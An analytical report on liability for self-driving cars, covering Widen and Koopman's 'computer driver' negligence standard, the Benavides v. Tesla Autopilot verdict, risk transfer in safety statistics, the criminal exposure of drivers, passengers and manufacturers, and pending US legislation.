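Many opponents see no need for a new category. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* argues that product liability has adapted to new technology many times and can do so again. In April 2026 the libertarian Reason Foundation opposed a Missouri bill that would have made automated vehicles subject to liability for both defects and negligent operation. The foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) says there is no evidence that existing standards are inadequate, and it adds that legislators can act if lawsuits reveal a gap.

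Widen and Koopman reply that courts will take years to settle the question and will reach different answers in different states. They also point to unsolved problems in criminal law in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), but a gap there does not prove one in civil law. Their point about small claims is stronger. If people with minor injuries cannot afford to sue, courts will issue few judgments that reveal the problem, and a legislature that waits for lawsuits may wait indefinitely.

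*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what product liability can do in a large case. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, and Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

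Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, about $128 million.

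In early 2024 Koopman and Widen wrote that Tesla had succeeded in blaming drivers. That is much less true after *Benavides*, in which the jury blamed both Tesla and the driver. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, in a case with a death, a severe injury and enough money at stake to pay for experts. It is poor evidence of how a claim for a less serious injury, such as a broken wrist, would fare. The case also concerned driver assistance with a human at the wheel, so it does not settle how a court would treat a car with no human driver.

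Their rules might not have shortened that trial much. The car would have been in supervisory mode, and the lawyers would have argued over whether it monitored McGee well enough and whether he should have known to intervene.

Marchant (2020) predicted that juries would be especially harsh on makers of cars with exotic AI and award punitive damages more often. One driver-assistance case is weak evidence for this prediction, but it suggests an advantage of the proposal for manufacturers. Ordinary negligence normally leads only to compensation, because punitive damages require worse conduct.

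### Strict liability and "reasonable" software

The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, once wanted to go further than Widen and Koopman. Its *Driven to Safety* (2017) called for strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays whether or not the car drove badly. If a pedestrian ran out from behind a bus and no careful driver could have stopped, the manufacturer would pay under strict liability. Under the computer driver rule it would owe nothing, just as a human driver would.

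Widen and Koopman keep the fault rule because it preserves the existing system, including the manufacturer's right to point to the victim's own negligence, which makes the rule easier to defend as equal treatment. Strict liability is simpler for the victim. It may also give better incentives when software reacts faster than any human could. The fault rule compares the software with a careful human, so it gives a company no reason to prevent crashes that only a machine could avoid. Product liability might cover some of these crashes, but such claims carry the expense that Widen and Koopman want to spare victims. By 2024, Koopman's understanding was that trial lawyers had come to like the duty of care.

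The legal standard concerns behaviour, so a jury does not need to know whether software thinks. This is the reply to the opposite complaint, that software cannot be reasonable because it has no judgement to exercise. Negligence law already judges people by their behaviour, so a driver who honestly tried hard but drove badly is still negligent. The title *Winning the Imitation Game* recalls Alan Turing's similar proposal to judge a machine by whether its answers could pass for a human's.

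Researchers also compare software with human driving. In *Being good (at driving)*, which Waymo posts on its research site, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) use the concept of "Drivership" to define good driving by what road users expect of human and automated drivers. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, Waymo compares its software with an imaginary human who is never impaired or distracted. Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver, who adjusts to the surroundings. The difference matters for a Waymo crash during a school drop-off in Santa Monica. Software may brake sooner than an attentive human once a child appears, yet be negligent because a careful driver would already have slowed down. The standard can apply to software, but parties will still argue over what a careful driver would have done.

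### Deaths in total and deaths in particular

Companies often propose a different standard, that the vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made this standard, known as a positive risk balance, a condition for licensing. Koopman and Widen accept it as necessary but not sufficient.

In their best-known hypothetical, automation halves road deaths, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They admit this is too specific to be likely. It also mixes the question of who is harmed with the question of how much life is lost. A child who dies loses more years of life than an adult, so someone who counted years instead of deaths might object too. An example they take from transport researcher Noah Goodall separates the two questions better. A vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians saves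 900 lives on net, but the 100 additional pedestrians did not choose to ride in it and would otherwise have lived. This is a risk transfer, in which harm shifts onto one group of road users even though total harm falls.

If the only choice were between that vehicle and no vehicle, forbidding such transfers would mean 900 more deaths. Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding risk transfer may limit the safety benefit. They would still avoid it, largely because they predict that the public will not accept it, but that prediction doesn't settle whether the public would be right.

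Their legal argument is stronger. Courts decide whether somebody drove negligently on a particular occasion, regardless of their record. As Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A good record can reduce a punishment, but it does not remove the duty to a person in a crosswalk.

Crash totals can also make automation software look safer when the improvement comes from another feature. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, automatic emergency braking would cut that to 80, and adding automated steering raises it to 90. The manufacturer can advertise a 10% improvement even though the steering added ten crashes. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite Goodall's estimate that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off.

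A fault standard has its own gap, because when a robotaxi brakes for no visible reason, the driver who runs into it usually takes the blame and the company owes little. Koopman and Widen therefore want safety statistics to include every crash, with blame considered separately.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) applied this reasoning to engineering. They proposed defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low overall risk is only one. Others might be obeying traffic law or not concentrating harm on a vulnerable group. Their examples include robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped to avoid a crash and blocked emergency vehicles. The fire department had reported 74 incidents of interference, 11 of them around the small and poor Tenderloin district. None was definitively shown to have injured anyone, so a count of injuries would miss the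 problem. The definition depends on who chooses the constraints, and Koopman and Widen leave that to "stakeholder requirements", which may conflict.

### What the newer mileage can answer

In early 2024 Koopman and Widen noted that robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each, while Americans drove about 74 million miles for every road death. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.04 deaths over three million miles. A company whose cars were ten times as deadly would probably still have had no deaths over that distance.

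Automated vehicles have now driven over 200 million miles in commercial operation on American roads, according to the Reason Foundation. Human drivers would cause about 2.7 deaths over that distance at the national rate. Even a fleet with no deaths would need about 222 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and any death would raise the requirement. The combined mileage is close to that minimum, but it mixes companies, cities and software versions. Widen said on the podcast that each software update should cancel the miles driven before it. Applied literally, that would make proof impossible for any company that keeps improving its product, though a major change is a good reason to discount the old miles.

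Less serious crashes happen often enough to provide an answer sooner. The Swiss Re study of Waymo found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with a human baseline drawn from 500,000 claims and more than 200 billion miles. Waymo took part in the study, but the difference is large. A 92% reduction means about one-twelfth as many claims, whereas death rates in Pennsylvania varied only about fivefold by road type, one of the factors that most worried Koopman and Widen.

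The study does not measure deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about a third of one death over 25.3 million miles. The two percentages also do not separate pedestrians from car occupants, so they cannot show whether risk has shifted from one group to the other. Koopman thinks a company with a tenth of the crashes will have about a tenth of the insurance costs, and that this saving should be its reward. The company would still owe compensation to a pedestrian whom a careful driver would not have hit.

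## Criminal liability, passengers and legislation: Widen's public role

In August 2023, Widen and Koopman asked in JURIST who might face criminal charges after a crash. Their example was a Level 3 car, which lets the human read or watch a film until it signals them to take over. Mercedes-Benz was about to offer one in Nevada and California. Suppose the car runs a red light without warning and kills a pedestrian while the human is watching a film. A prosecutor could try to charge the human or the manufacturer, but American law was unclear on the criminal liability of either.

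### Charging the human

The nearest real case is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to an "undesignated" felony, which an Arizona court can later reduce to a misdemeanour. Shortly before, a Tesla owner in California had pleaded no contest over a crash that killed two people while Autopilot was on. Streetsblog's *How automakers can stop humans from over relying on automated safety tech* (2022) suggested that the owner might be the first American charged with a felony for not taking control when a widely sold driver-assistance system failed.

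Software was steering, braking and setting the speed in both crashes, but prosecutors argued that the human remained ultimately responsible. Tesla's manual required constant attention. Uber classed its system as Level 4, which needs no human help in a finished product, but had assigned the safety driver to prevent crashes during testing. Widen and Koopman thought the prosecutors had ignored "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. This tendency may still help explain why neither defendant went to jail. Koopman recalled on the Center for Auto Safety podcast that the facts in Arizona were also disputed: the official account was that a phone had distracted the driver, while the driver said the company required them to use that phone.

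The person in the Level 3 car has a defence that the other two lacked, because the manufacturer told them they could look away. Widen and Koopman warn that an owner's manual does not bind a court, which could hold the person in the driver's seat responsible whenever any automation is on. But a jury would probably still give the manual weight. Negligent homicide requires serious carelessness, which is hard to prove against someone who used a feature as its maker intended. A conviction therefore looks less likely than in Arizona. Customers would still be buying the car without a law that rules out a conviction, so Widen and Koopman thought manufacturers should be eager for state legislatures to settle the point.

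The human's position is worse if the car prompts them to take over shortly before the crash. A European standard allows ten seconds, and Widen and Koopman use the same period in their civil proposal, but no American state had adopted that standard when they wrote. They also ask what should happen when the car's driving has already created a situation from which no reasonable driver could recover, even with ten seconds.

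### Charging the company

For the manufacturer, Widen and Koopman gave two examples, a car that runs a red light and one that exceeds the speed limit by enough to be a felony. It may be that nobody at the company decided the car should run the light, but speeding can result from a deliberate choice. On the podcast, Widen recalled that Tesla's programmers had apparently decided to let cars roll through stop signs, which is illegal but common among human drivers. If somebody died because of such a choice, a prosecutor could investigate who made it and what they knew.

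The missed light is harder to prosecute. Mixon (2026), in *No box for robot*, explains that California's homicide offenses above the level of criminal negligence require a guilty state of mind in a particular defendant. A traffic violation doesn't, so the state can pursue a company for one without proving intent.

Mixon, an attorney at the California Court of Appeal, also describes a pending manslaughter case in Harris County, Texas. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a woman inside. According to the arrest affidavit, the car was traveling at 73 miles an hour and the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the software. Investigators found earlier searches on the driver's phone about whether the self-driving feature was aggressive enough. Tesla sells that feature with speed profiles from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Prosecutors may use a preference for aggressive driving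 as evidence against the driver, although Tesla's engineers designed the settings that cater to it.

Arizona prosecutors chose not to charge Uber. Widen said on the podcast that a theory of the computer driver might have supported a case against the company. Such a case would go well beyond the civil proposal, which only makes the manufacturer pay. A conviction also assigns blame, and the legal fiction would let a court blame the company without identifying anyone there who had done wrong. Prosecutors could avoid that problem by proving that managers released software they knew to be dangerous, but they would then need the expensive technical investigation that the computer driver was meant to make unnecessary.

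### The drunk passenger and the button

In two 2025 papers, Widen and the engineer Marilyn Wolf questioned whether a drunk robotaxi passenger, who does no driving, is safe from prosecution. They presented the first, *Law as a Design Consideration for Automated Vehicles*, at a European engineering conference in March. In *Human Masters/Robot Servants*, a longer article that followed in the *Journal of Law and Mobility*, they argue that engineers should treat a passenger's legal exposure as a safety risk, because someone who owes more than their insurance covers can face financial ruin. They propose that engineers, lawyers, managers and marketers decide together which controls to put in a car meant to carry drunk people.

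One such control is the button in Waymo's app that ends the ride early by making the car pull over. Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks* reported Widen's view that the button gives the passenger "a certain amount of control", and that some states require surprisingly little control for a person to count as a driver. If the car then hit someone, a prosecutor might charge the passenger with drunk driving or manslaughter.

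Much depends on the wording of each state's law. California uses three related terms, which the California Senate Committee on Public Safety sets out in *AB 2502* (2026).

| Term | Meaning in California | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | A person who "drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle" | The Vehicle Code in general |
| Operator | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage" | The rules on automated vehicles |
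| Drive a vehicle | No definition in statute; courts require intentional movement of the vehicle | Drunk driving and intoxicated manslaughter |

A passenger who starts a ride from the back seat could arguably be the operator. That does not make them guilty of drunk driving, because the offence uses the word "drive", and the California Supreme Court has distinguished driving from operating or having physical control. Under the state's jury instructions, a person drives by intentionally making a vehicle move through actual physical control over it. A slight movement is enough, so a drunk front-seat passenger who grabs the steering wheel can count as driving.

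Someone who taps the button also makes the car move towards the kerb, but the software chooses the path and steers. According to the Senate committee's analysis, driving may be "very difficult to establish" against a back-seat passenger who never touches a control that moves the car. The button is therefore a weak basis for a drunk-driving charge in California. It creates a greater legal risk for passengers in states that also punish drunk people for being in "actual physical control", since a court there might decide that being able to use the button is enough. Like Widen and Wolf, Keeffe (2023) sees a risk under existing statutes, arguing in *Designated Driver-Less Cars?* that Georgia law already supports liability for intoxicated drivers of automated vehicles.

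The Gazetteer SF article mentioned no passenger who had faced such a charge. Koopman asked in it whether the industry would "wait for some poor person to be the poster child", which implies that he knew of none.

Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it would bear the liability the law imposed on it, and that passengers would not be responsible for injury or damage caused by the car. This should reassure passengers about compensation, but a company cannot promise that prosecutors will not charge its customers. Jeff Farah, head of the industry association AVIA, did not address the research directly, but said that automated vehicles remove distracted and impaired driving and that AVIA wants them to fit into existing liability law. His point about safety is a reason to be careful in publicizing the risk, because a drunk person who fears prosecution in a robotaxi might drive home instead. It is also a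 good reason to pass the law that Widen and Koopman want, which would protect any passenger who had not behaved recklessly or negligently.

In 2026 California nearly passed a law under which using a car that needs no supervision, and never asks a human to take over, would not count as driving. Legislators added the provision in August to AB 2502, a bill aimed mainly at drunk people who rely on driver assistance. A drunk person in a Level 3 car would still have counted as driving. According to CalMatters' *AB 2502* (2026), the bill passed its final votes 79–0 and 40–0, and the governor vetoed it on 27 September. He objected that it left terms such as "driver support features" undefined, so police and courts might have to study a car's software to decide whether anyone had driven it. He asked for a broader framework the following year. The bill's published record does not cite Widen or Wolf.

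### Owners who were not in the car

Widen and Wolf also worry about owners who are not in their automated car when it crashes. In some states, an owner is vicariously liable for a driver they allowed to use the car, and must pay even if they did nothing wrong. The article's title recalls the old law of master and servant, under which an employer is liable for an employee's negligence. A court that treated the software as the owner's driver could apply a similar rule. Suppose an owner with $100,000 of insurance rents out an automated car through a ride-hailing app, and it causes $1 million of injuries. The owner could owe the remaining $900,000, even though they had no power to change the software.

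Lyft's chief executive described such a rental scheme in February 2025. Later that year, Widen commented on Tesla's plans in a Forbes article headlined "Elon Musk's Robotaxi Dream Could Be A Liability Nightmare For Tesla And Its Owners". The University of Miami School of Law's *Focus on Faculty* (2025) lists the article among its professors' press appearances.

Widen and Wolf ask Congress to protect owner-occupants with changes modelled on the Graves Amendment, a federal law that shields car rental companies from liability for crashes their customers cause. The comparison is imperfect because the victim can still sue a rental customer who crashes, but an empty automated car has no negligent human driver to sue. A shield for owners alone could leave the victim with only a product liability claim, so it would need to come with a duty on the manufacturer, as in Widen's work with Koopman.

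### What Widen asked lawmakers to do

In September 2023, Widen and Koopman called on the federal government to act. California had just let robotaxi companies expand in San Francisco over the city's objections, and one car had got stuck in wet cement and another had collided with a fire engine. They compared the industry to the early American railways, which opposed air brakes and automatic couplers, lost the public's goodwill and then faced heavy regulation.

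They wanted to require companies to follow industry safety standards, as NHTSA had proposed in 2020. They also wanted a duty of care towards other road users, with the manufacturer responsible, more transparent crash reports, and limited power for cities to oversee operations and check that testing was fair.

Widen's other public appearances are less well documented. The Center for Auto Safety introduced its 2024 podcast by saying that Widen and Koopman had been testifying to state legislatures, but did not name any hearings. On the podcast, Widen criticized a Washington State bill that would have made the automated driving system the driver. He objected that software has no assets. The University of Miami notice of the 2023 Vienna panel does not record what Widen argued there.

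Congress has not passed the law they asked for. The main House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to submit "safety cases", structured arguments with evidence that a vehicle is safe. This partly meets their request on standards. But the bill would not create new liability rules or protect companies from ordinary lawsuits, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It passed a subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 and was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2026. A Senate bill from December 2025, the Stay in Your Lane Act, focuses more on limiting where the vehicles may operate. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

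Greenberg Traurig also mentions a "reasonable computer driver" standard that scholars are debating and no legislature has adopted. The phrase is close to Widen and Koopman's own, though the firm does not name them. The mention suggests that practising lawyers know the idea, but it is not evidence that the idea has influenced legislation.

California has gone further on traffic violations. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a car for an illegal U-turn, found nobody in the driver's seat and had no one to cite. Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority because the driving looked dangerous. The department can then suspend or revoke the company's permit, or limit where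 and when its cars operate. The law also requires an emergency hotline and a way for police to have cars moved out of an area within two minutes.

The notice makes the company answerable to a regulator but, as Mixon stresses, it is not a fine or a citation. It also does not compensate injured people or establish a duty of care. Local police can start the process, but the state decides what happens next, so cities still lack the oversight powers that Widen and Koopman wanted for them. Such powers could also matter outside California. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin, Texas.

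### Do lawsuits delay safer cars?

Some commentators think the greater danger is delay. Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026) points to Waymo's much lower rates of injury and property damage claims and asks why politicians oppose the cars. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) says the biggest obstacle to safer vehicles is the industry that profits from road injuries and deaths. Casey's scholarly objection in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) is that conventional liability law can protect accident victims without drastic change.

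The argument about delay is strengthened by the fact that equal rules can cost a company more than they cost human drivers. Suppose human drivers negligently kill ten people, each death justifies $5 million in damages, and each driver has $50,000 of insurance and no savings. The families collect $500,000 in total. If robotaxis replaced those drivers and negligently killed one person, the company would owe $5 million, ten times as much, even though nine fewer people had died.

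But that cost is small per mile. At the national rate of one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cover 740 million miles for every ten deaths. Over that distance, $5 million is about 0.7 cents a mile. Injury claims would add to this, but compensation for deaths would hardly stop a company with such a good record. Punitive damages could matter much more, since an award of $200 million, as in *Benavides*, would add about 27 cents a mile.

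Greenberg Traurig reports that some carmakers have pulled back from Level 3 because of the liability risk, which is better evidence of delay than the opinion articles offer. The firm attributes the risk to handovers, where both the manufacturer and the human may be liable if the car signals for a takeover too late or the human fails to respond. A statute could reduce uncertainty about who is liable by specifying when responsibility passes, though a manufacturer might still avoid Level 3 if the statute made it responsible for most of the drive.
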